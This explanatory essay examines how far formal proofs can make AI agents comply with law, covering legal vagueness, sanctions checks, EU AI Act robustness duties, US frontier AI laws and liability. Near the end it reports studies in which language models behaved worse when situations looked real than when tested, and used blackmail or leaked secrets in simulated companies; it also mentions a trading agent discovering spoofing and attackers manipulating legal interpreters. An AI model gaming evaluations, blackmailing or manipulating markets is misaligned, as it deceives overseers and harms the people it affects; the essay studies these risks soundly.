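*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) uses a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park to argue that a general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by debatable cases. A car is clearly a vehicle, but roller skates and toy cars are debatable. An AI agent would face the same question if it were planning a route for a knee-high, six-wheeled delivery robot and the shortest way led through the park. Hart wrote that "Logic is silent on how to classify particulars". Logic can show that the rule excludes the robot if the robot is a vehicle, but someone still has to decide whether it is one.

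A longer definition would not remove the problem. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart explains that legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. If they define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, they settle the case of the robot but also ban electric wheelchairs, perhaps without having thought about them. Hart therefore treats open texture as a permanent feature of general rules, not a sign of careless drafting.

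Vagueness is a much greater problem for some laws than for others. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by whether the law's content is decided before or after people act. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule because the legislature chooses the number before anyone drives. "Reasonable care" is a standard because a court decides after an accident what care was required. A verifier can check that a car's speed never exceeds 50 km/h, but it can't check for reasonable care until someone has specified which precautions were worth taking, and that depends on the circumstances. For example, stopping at every junction to look and listen usually causes only a short delay, but that delay matters much more if a passenger is bleeding to death.

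Montana once had no numeric daytime speed limit and instead required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" for the conditions. Police stopped Rudy Stanko for driving a nearly new sports car at 85 miles an hour on a dry, almost empty road. The officer considered this too fast but did not say what speed would have been acceptable, and the state's attorney general could not say either. The maker of a self-driving car would therefore have had no number to put in its specification. The Montana Supreme Court struck down the provision in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) because drivers could not tell in advance what was criminal.

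The ruling also counts somewhat against premise 2, since it limits how much a criminal law can leave for later decision. But the limit is loose: the court noted that the state could still prosecute people for careless or reckless driving, and those offences are also defined by standards.

Writing a specification in advance therefore often means choosing an interpretation. According to *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), three experienced coders once translated the same provisions of Australian copyright law into logic. Even after they agreed on a common set of terms, their rules were only 10% to 30% similar when counting exact matches, and 26% to 53% similar when counting matches in meaning.

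AI models also disagree. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, used a solver to compare nine models' translations of ten provisions of EU law. One provision restricts AI systems that use biometric data to sort people by race. The models split about evenly on whether it prohibits using such systems for law enforcement, and legal commentators are also divided. The solver can detect such disagreements but cannot resolve them.

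One might try to avoid premise 1 by having a language model interpret the law while the agent runs. A verified checker could then guarantee that the agent acts only with the interpreter's approval. That requirement is still a fixed specification, and meeting it doesn't guarantee that the action is legal. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects to the assumption that a contested legal term has one correct meaning for a model to find. A judge would ordinarily compare several definitions, weigh policy and justify the choice. An attacker could also try to manipulate the interpreter into a favorable reading.

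### Exceptions that nobody listed

Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate, argued that even seemingly clear cases can be uncertain. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his example of a group that wanted to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought that nobody could tell whether the rule excluded this one without considering the rule's purpose.

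Legal rules are often defeasible, meaning that a new fact can overturn a conclusion that followed from the facts already known. Suppose an AI agent controls the locks in a block of flats and must not open a tenant's door without consent. Its makers have added exceptions for fires, floods and court orders. A neighbour reports that a tenant has collapsed behind a locked door. The agent provably follows its specification and keeps the door shut, although many legal systems excuse someone who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm.

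Languages such as Catala can represent any exception that someone has written down, but not exceptions that nobody thought of. The agent's makers could add "or whenever this is necessary to prevent serious harm", but the agent would have to interpret that standard. A burglar would also know to invent a story about serious harm.

### Choices before the first formula

Kolt and colleagues list five decisions that designers face when they want an AI system to follow legal rules. The last column applies these decisions to an agent that pays a company's invoices.

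| Decision | Options in the survey | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | The place where the system operates or has its servers, or the location of its developer, deployer or user | A French company uses an agent hosted in Ireland to pay a supplier in Texas |
| Areas of law | Private law, such as agency and tort, or public law, such as criminal law | The agent checks sanctions only, or also checks for fraud |
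| Interpretive method | Following the text, or the purpose behind it | A ban on "transferring funds" may or may not cover gift cards |
| Level of assurance | Probabilistic specifications or formal guarantees | A measured error rate, or a proof that no payment goes to a listed name |
| Enforcement | Technical measures or legal sanctions | A checker blocks the payment, or the company pays a fine |

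A formal guarantee is only one option in one row, and its legal meaning depends on the first three choices.

When one jurisdiction forbids what another permits, the designer can make the system follow the stricter law. New York lets a participant record a phone call without the others' consent, while California generally requires everyone's consent for a confidential call. An agent that records only after everyone consents satisfies both laws, even if someone on the call is hiding their location.

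An agent can't obey every law when one requires what another forbids. A French law from 1968 makes it an offence to send certain business information abroad as evidence, except through treaty procedures. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that American courts may order companies to produce evidence despite that law. An agent that manages documents for a French company may have to choose between disobeying an American order and breaking French law. If the specification includes both duties and the treaty procedure is too slow, no action satisfies it. A verifier can report the contradiction, but someone has to decide which duty takes priority. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates an agent that runs legal rules as code. It describes such conflicts as routine in real systems of rules but provides no priorities for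 resolving them.

The law can also change after the proof is finished. Suppose an agent is proven never to pay anyone on its copy of a government's sanctions list. If the government adds a supplier on Tuesday morning and the agent pays that supplier in the afternoon using Monday's list, the proof is still valid but the payment is illegal. Downloading the list before every payment fixes this, because the names are only data. If the government amends the rule itself, the specification changes and the developer needs a new proof.

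### Orders that look the same

Whether an act is illegal can depend on intent. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) defines spoofing, which US law bans, as placing bids or offers with the intent to cancel them before they trade. Suppose a trading agent bids for 10,000 shares and cancels 30 seconds later. The exchange's record may be the same whether the agent placed the bid to buy and cancelled because the price moved, which is lawful, or placed it to create a false impression of demand, which is spoofing.

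Kolt and colleagues caution that concepts such as intent can't be applied straightforwardly to AI systems. Yet according to *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a simulated trader that learned by trial and error, with profit as its only goal, discovered spoofing as a strategy without anyone suggesting it.

Engineers can replace intent with a pattern that a program can recognise. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, built a market simulator with several such patterns. One flags a trader who places an unusually large order near the best price, trades on the opposite side, and then cancels the order within three minutes while it is almost entirely unfilled. They say their patterns are not a complete legal test and do not estimate intent.

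An automated search found ways to split up orders that triggered none of the written patterns, so a proof that an agent never triggers them would not rule out all manipulation. A detector trained on data caught all 2,400 evasive sessions in the test, but it also flagged 15% of the sessions of a large, legitimate market maker, a trader that continually offers both to buy and to sell.

### Correct reasoning from false facts

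An attacker can defeat even a precise rule by lying about the facts. US sanctions law generally blocks payments to a company if sanctioned people together own 50% or more of it. Suppose an AI agent pays invoices through a checker that provably enforces this threshold. A sanctioned businessman owns 60% of a supplier but sends a forged share register that shows 40%. The checker correctly applies the rule to the forged figure and allows an illegal payment. The company using the agent can face a civil penalty even if it did not know who really owned the supplier.

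This attack needs no jailbreak and no access to the model or the checker. The proof shows that the payment is lawful if the recorded facts are true, but the law applies to the actual facts. If the set of attacks A includes forged documents, a system that receives only documents cannot prove anything about who really owns the supplier. The developer can require a digitally signed extract from an official register, but the guarantee then depends on the register being accurate.

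Some laws, such as the EU's sanctions regulation on Russia, exempt people from liability if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that their actions would break the law. The agent can help the company's defence by recording every check it makes. But "reasonable cause to suspect" is another standard, and a court may find that a slightly odd signature should have prompted a phone call.

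Facts can also be in dispute when nobody is lying. Suppose an agent that buys food for a restaurant chain cancels a contract because the fish arrived spoiled, and the supplier blames the chain's freezer. The cancellation is lawful only if the supplier was at fault, but the agent has only a delivery note and a temperature log when it cancels. A court may decide who was at fault a year later, after hearing from drivers, kitchen staff and a refrigeration expert.

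### How much of the law is already settled

These obstacles can make law seem less certain than it is. Hart used the park example to argue against legal realists, who he thought had exaggerated the law's uncertainty by concentrating on difficult appeals. Schauer notes that Karl Llewellyn, a leading realist, had seen the same problem. Llewellyn said that lawsuits bear the same relation to ordinary disputes as homicidal mania does to normal life. Most people pay their bills and stop at red lights without a judge interpreting the law for them.

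Many rules are precise where they need to be. Heydari and Leowald use German deadlines as an example. If an event on Friday 29 January 2027 starts a one-month period, the period would normally end on 29 February. That date does not exist in 2027, so the period ends on the last day of the month, 28 February. Because this is a Sunday, the deadline moves to Monday 1 March. A proof could show that an agent that files court documents gets this calculation right for every date, given a correct calendar of public holidays.

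They also argue that court decisions steadily settle open questions. Suppose a court rules that a moped is a vehicle because it is motorised and fast enough to endanger pedestrians, and that these reasons outweigh its recreational use. A later court must then rule that a motorised scooter posing the same danger is also a vehicle. The precedent does not decide the case of an ambulance, which involves a reason the first court never weighed.

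This is a good account of how law becomes more definite, but precedents are less stable than axioms. In one of the cited cases, an appeals court followed an earlier decision about a similar platform and held that a dredge was not a vessel. The US Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 2005. A verifier that used the earlier decision as a premise would have proved the wrong answer.

The law's clarity in ordinary cases also gives less protection against an attacker, who can send an agent only requests near the edge of a rule. Such requests can be as unrepresentative as lawsuits, since people tend to litigate the doubtful cases.

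### Checking the structure of an argument

For questions that require judgement, Heydari and Leowald propose checking the structure of the reasoning. Their example is whether the US Congress may regulate an activity because it substantially affects commerce between states. Courts consider five factors, including whether the activity is economic and whether its link to interstate commerce is too remote. A language model would assess each factor and give reasons. The verifier would then check that the model had addressed all five in the right order and that its conclusion followed from its assessments.

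Such a check could catch a missing factor or an invalid step, and show a human reviewer which steps depend on judgement, but it would not show that those judgements are right. If a clever brief leads the model to classify growing vegetables for one's own kitchen as "economic" or as not "economic", the verifier accepts either classification. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge this limit, and they have not yet compared their design with other legal AI systems.

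Even the test's structure can involve a disputed interpretation. In their version, a non-economic activity fails the test whatever the other factors show. But in 2000 the Supreme Court expressly declined to adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of non-economic activities. A verifier using the stricter structure could therefore reject an argument that a court would accept.

### Staying well inside the law

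The best reply to the numbered argument accepts both premises. Let L be the set of lawful actions and S the set of actions that a formal rule allows. Compliance does not require S to equal L. It requires only that

S ⊆ L

which means that everything the formal rule allows is lawful. The delivery company can keep its robots out of every park, as long as they have another lawful route. A verifier can then prove that the planned routes never cross a park's mapped boundary, and nobody has to decide whether the robot is a vehicle. A lawyer still has to confirm that S lies inside L, but this is much easier than finding the exact edge of L.

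The same approach can sometimes deal with intent. A trading agent that can neither cancel its orders nor give them a short expiry time cannot carry out the spoofing described above. The simulated trader in *The Agentic Regulator* needed to place and cancel orders to use that strategy. But an agent restricted in this way could hardly work as a market maker, which has to withdraw its offers whenever prices move.

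The cautious way to obey a prohibition is usually to do less, but there may be no cautious choice when two duties conflict. Suppose the law forbids a counselling service to reveal what clients tell it, but requires it to warn the police if a client makes a serious threat against someone. A chatbot runs the service at night, and a client writes that his brother "won't see Christmas". Either warning the police or staying silent could break the law, depending on whether the message counts as a serious threat.

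Suppose threats could be scored from 0 to 10, and a court would draw the line for "serious" somewhere between 4 and 6. Wherever the line falls, silence is lawful below 4 and a warning is lawful at 6 or above. At 5, silence is unlawful if the line is at 4.5, and a warning is unlawful if the line is at 5.5, so no formal rule can pick an action that is certain to be lawful. Passing the message to a person leaves that person with the same choice and uses up time. The chatbot could ask the client what he meant, which may settle the matter if he is sincere. But someone who wants to send armed police to his brother's house can keep his answers just as ambiguous.

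Lawmakers can solve this problem with a safe harbour, a precise set of conditions that the law accepts as sufficient. If the law excused every good-faith warning about a threat of 4 or more, the chatbot could warn about those threats and stay silent about lesser ones. It would act lawfully wherever the court set the threshold, though it would break confidentiality with more clients who meant no harm.

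Regulators already make many vague legal terms more specific. Hart describes legislatures that require a "fair rate" or a "safe system" of work and leave an agency to specify what that means for each industry. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that agencies also clarify vague statutes through advisory opinions and guidance. US health privacy rules contain a safe harbour that lets a hospital treat records as anonymous if it removes 18 listed kinds of identifier and does not actually know that what remains could identify a patient. A verifier can prove that a program leaves the corresponding database fields empty, although names in a doctor's free-text notes are harder to find. The proof does not cover what the hospital knows.

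A safe harbour makes S ⊆ L a matter of law instead of a lawyer's opinion, but it also gives an agent a reason to exploit the edge of S. Hernandez Delgado warns that an agent optimising for the letter of the law may find the nearest strategy that the wording does not block. To follow the law's spirit, an agent would need the moral and social judgement that formal rules were supposed to make unnecessary. An agent releasing the health records could remove all 18 identifiers but leave in a rare diagnosis from which a neighbour recognises the patient. The release would still fall within the safe harbour if the hospital did not know that the diagnosis could identify the patient.

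## What AI law requires and how far a proof would satisfy it

The EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require safeguards, documents, tests and incident reports, and Illinois also requires independent audits. None of these laws requires a company to prove formally that its AI system obeys a rule. A company can include such a proof in its evidence, but the proof doesn't replace the rest of what the laws require.

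These laws impose duties on companies, whereas a formal guarantee concerns a system's behaviour. A developer can comply even if its model occasionally gives a forbidden answer. It can also break the law without its model ever causing harm, for instance by failing to publish a required document.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act has detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants and safety components of medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and must withstand outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, adversarial examples and several other kinds of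 attack.

Article 15 lists kinds of attack but doesn't specify their strength or what share of inputs has to pass. Verification requires a numerical limit on the attack, such as a change of at most 8/255 to each colour value. The maker of an image classifier also can't tell from the article whether a certified accuracy of 35% is appropriate. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for what counts as appropriate and ways to match safeguards to the risk, but regulators don't have to adopt them.

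The article also lets providers combine prevention with detection and response, so a company could rely partly on noticing an attack quickly and repairing the damage. A robustness proof doesn't show how well the company would do that.

Article 15 describes the attackers as "unauthorised third parties". A stranger who hides instructions in a web page clearly fits that description, but a customer who jailbreaks a system they are entitled to use fits it less well. The duty does not apply yet, so no court has had to decide whether such a customer counts.

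As evidence of compliance, the Act requires technical documentation that includes robustness metrics and signed test reports. A provider may add a certificate. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, the provider assesses its own compliance, so no outsider has to check the certificate before the system goes on sale. The Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models explicitly include adversarial testing but not formal proof.

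The EU comes closest to stating a threat model in its ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, also covers systems built for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. They must also take account of foreseeable ways to bypass them without significant technical modification.

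This gives a rough set of attacks A, the foreseeable tricks that leave the system largely unmodified. It doesn't specify how much reduction is enough. Whether a realistic image is unlawful depends on the consent of the person shown, which a program can't determine from the image.

### Standards and the new timetable

The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the harmonised standards were late. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the standards could make a word like "appropriate" more precise.

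According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. Authorities must then presume that a system that meets the standard complies with the law. This presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the legal requirement, according to the Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*.

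The first standard to get this status is EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. It became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that it creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which concerns how a company organises its work. The standard does not cover Article 15, so a company could meet it with a model that nobody knows how to verify.

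prEN 18282, a cybersecurity standard that would apply directly to attacks, is still a draft. It went out for comment in May 2026, according to iTeh's *prEN 18282*. The standard is meant to give objective criteria for deciding whether a safeguard adequately deals with a given vulnerability, including adversarial examples, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026) by the German standards body DIN. If the final version accepts a robustness certificate as meeting one of those criteria, and the Commission cites the standard, the certificate will gain legal weight it does not have today.

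Much therefore depends on how the standards bodies write these criteria, and they are in a hurry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the final vote if it passes its public enquiry, with experts dealing with the comments in the next version. That saves time but could leave known faults in the first edition. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

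A high-risk system can also meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. If the system meets that law's essential requirements, the EU treats it as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers that part. The main product requirements apply from December 2027, and the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first supporting standard appeared on 18 November 2026. The manufacturer must still show accuracy and robustness to ordinary errors separately.

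An international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), already covers proofs about neural networks. It describes how to use formal methods to assess robustness and report the results, but it doesn't set the level of robustness a product needs. Following it also creates no presumption of compliance with Article 15 unless the Commission cites the standard or a European version of it.

If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new duties apply, the Digital Omnibus lets it keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A verifier's certificate, however, lapses after even a small round of retraining.

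### Frontier AI laws in three US states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to the largest developers of the most capable models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the two newer laws.

| Law | When it applies | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Technical documentation, including robustness metrics and test reports |
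| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A published safety framework, reports on new models, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits, besides duties similar to those in the other two states |

The California and New York laws partly address whether a model itself behaves lawfully. Kolt and colleagues point out that both refer to the risk of a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The developer has to manage this risk but does not have to show that it is zero.

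SB 53 could still make a formal guarantee binding on a company that offers one. A large developer must follow its own published framework and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If the framework promised that a verified checker would approve every action of the company's internal agents, running an agent without the checker would break the law. A cautious company might therefore prefer a vaguer promise, such as "appropriate controls". The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that advertises a model as "provably safe" would be wise to state the threat model too.

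Proofs are well suited to independent audits because an auditor can rerun a small proof checker and get the same answer as the company, which is rarely possible with a red-teaming exercise. The auditor would still have to judge whether the proved rule matters and whether the company runs the system it verified.

### Aviation

Aviation has more experience with proof as evidence. Since 2011, DO-333, a supplement to the main standard for airborne software, has explained how developers can use formal methods in place of some tests. The main standard relies on tracing code back to written requirements, but nobody can trace an individual weight in a neural network to a requirement in that way.

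The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined this problem in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA, 2023). Their example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing from sensor data. An engineer can state useful properties of such a network in numbers. A small change in the readings should not change the estimate much, and signs of greater wear should not increase it. As with ACAS Xu, the inputs are measurements with known meanings.

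ForMuLA was a study and created no obligation. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed proposals for trustworthy AI in aviation. The Digital Omnibus then added a paragraph to seven articles of the EU's civil aviation regulation. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must now take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account whenever it uses those seven articles to make rules about AI safety components. Aviation authorities keep their own certification procedures.

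Ladner and colleagues call formal guarantees essential for certification in safety-critical applications. Such guarantees are a reasonable engineering goal, but the amendment does not require them.

### What a certificate is worth after an accident

Once someone has been harmed, the value of a certificate depends on the legal basis of the claim.

In a negligence case, the court decides whether the company took reasonable care. A certificate is good evidence that the company looked systematically for a certain kind of failure, but it is not conclusive evidence of reasonable care, because a careful company might also have guarded against other failures.

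The absence of a certificate could also become evidence. In 1932 a US appeals court ruled on the *T.J. Hooper*, one of two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If AI makes proofs about ordinary software cheap to produce, a company that skips an easy one may not be able to defend itself by pointing out that its competitors skipped it too.

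A presumption of conformity only helps a company show a regulator that it met a particular requirement, and the regulator can still rebut the presumption. It does not decide whether the company has to compensate a victim.

Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. In Germany the registered keeper of a car is generally liable for injuries caused by its operation, even if nobody was at fault. A proof that the car's software kept a safe distance would not remove that liability, though it might help the keeper's insurer recover money from someone else.

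The EU's new product liability directive lies between these cases. It covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A certificate may help show that one component was not defective.

Italy introduced criminal penalties on 30 September 2026 for failing to adopt required technical safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. A proof about safeguards other than the required ones would presumably not be a defence.

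### A certified insulin pump

Suppose a company starts selling an insulin pump in 2029. A small neural network reads the patient's glucose level from a wireless sensor and chooses a dose. A verifier has proved that, for every reading r above 6 millimoles per litre, the dose is at most (r − 6)/2 units, and that the pump gives nothing at lower readings.

If each unit lowers this patient's glucose by 2, and the true level before the dose is g, then the level afterwards is at least

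g − 2 × (r − 6)/2 = 6 − (r − g)

The maker guarantees that the sensor never reads more than 1 too high, so r − g is at most 1 and a dose never takes the patient below 5, a comfortably safe level.

A nearby attacker sends the pump false readings that are 4 too high. The patient's true level is 7, but the pump receives 11 and gives 2.5 units. The level falls to 2, low enough to cause a seizure, and the patient goes to hospital. The proof is still correct, and the network obeyed its dose limit, but the threat model covered an inaccurate sensor and not a forged signal.

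In a negligence claim, the company could use the certificate to show that it designed the dosing network carefully. The patient's lawyer would ask why the pump accepted readings without checking who sent them. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that someone nearby could change the settings of certain Medtronic insulin pumps by radio, so a careful maker would have considered such an attack. The written threat model might help the patient, because it shows that the company listed the errors it would guard against and left out this attack.

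Article 15 would apply by then, since a pump like this would normally count as high-risk. The attacker is an unauthorised third party. A pump that accepts any radio signal is hard to describe as resilient, and the certificate does not address that weakness.

The patient's strongest claim is probably under the product liability directive. A court could find the pump defective, however careful the company was, because people are entitled to expect protection against a well-known attack. Under the directive, the company couldn't reduce its liability by showing that a hacker also contributed to the harm. It could defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but the 2019 warning would make that very difficult.

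The company could have avoided the problem by having the sensor sign each reading with a cryptographic key and by verifying the code that checks the signature. The guarantee would then cover an attacker with a radio, but not one who steals the key or tampers with the sensor.

### Agents with a duty to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose going beyond the duties of companies. They argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse unlawful actions even when those actions would benefit their users. They worry that the market may otherwise favour "AI henchmen", which serve their users regardless of the law.

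As Hernandez Delgado describes the proposal, the law would impose duties directly on agents without giving them the rights of a person. In high-risk areas, especially government, an agent would need certification that it meets a set standard of lawfulness before anyone could use it. Elsewhere, lighter measures such as public evaluations might be enough. Courts could also treat contracts that an agent obtained unlawfully as void.

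Hernandez Delgado finds the legal part workable. Spanish investment funds are not legal persons, yet they have their own tax numbers and assets, and authorities can fine them. They also need approval before they operate. An AI agent could similarly have a separate fund to pay its fines, and a regulator could review the agent's approval after major retraining.

The technical part is much weaker, because certification would rest on tests and an agent may obey the law only when it appears to be under evaluation. Hernandez Delgado cites a 2025 study of 25 language models in which five were more likely to produce harmful outputs when the situation looked like real use than when it looked like a test. Another 2025 experiment put 16 models in simulated companies, where some used blackmail or leaked secrets. Explicit instructions not to do so made this less common but didn't stop it. Those models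 are now old, but newer ones also recognise tests, so the objection still holds.

Researchers gave eight models 322 requests that would violate the laws of war, and most of the models refused more than 90% of them. But the requests were openly unlawful, and an attacker would disguise them.

Hernandez Delgado suggests three remedies. One is a legal benchmark that measures whether a model refuses unlawful requests under pressure, gives sound legal reasons and still helps with lawful requests. This would make developers' claims easier to compare, but a model that recognises the benchmark could behave well only during the test. Another is to train models on many examples of law-abiding AI, so that lawful conduct becomes part of how they represent themselves. This may make violations rarer, but nobody can yet prove that it prevents them.

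The third remedy is external control, which includes monitoring the agent, limiting what it can do and being able to shut it down. Some of these controls can come with a formal guarantee. A verified gateway that blocks payments to listed names works just as well whether the agent is law-abiding or only pretending to be. A certification scheme could therefore require proofs for the few rules a gateway can enforce, and repeated testing for everything else. Hernandez Delgado also wants new tests whenever an agent gets new tools, more autonomy or a different environment.

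Giving duties to agents must not let companies escape their own. Suppose a certified agent has a fund of €1 million and unlawfully causes €5 million of damage. If the victims can claim only against the fund, they lose €4 million, and the company has little reason to care whether the agent's good behaviour in the certification tests was genuine.
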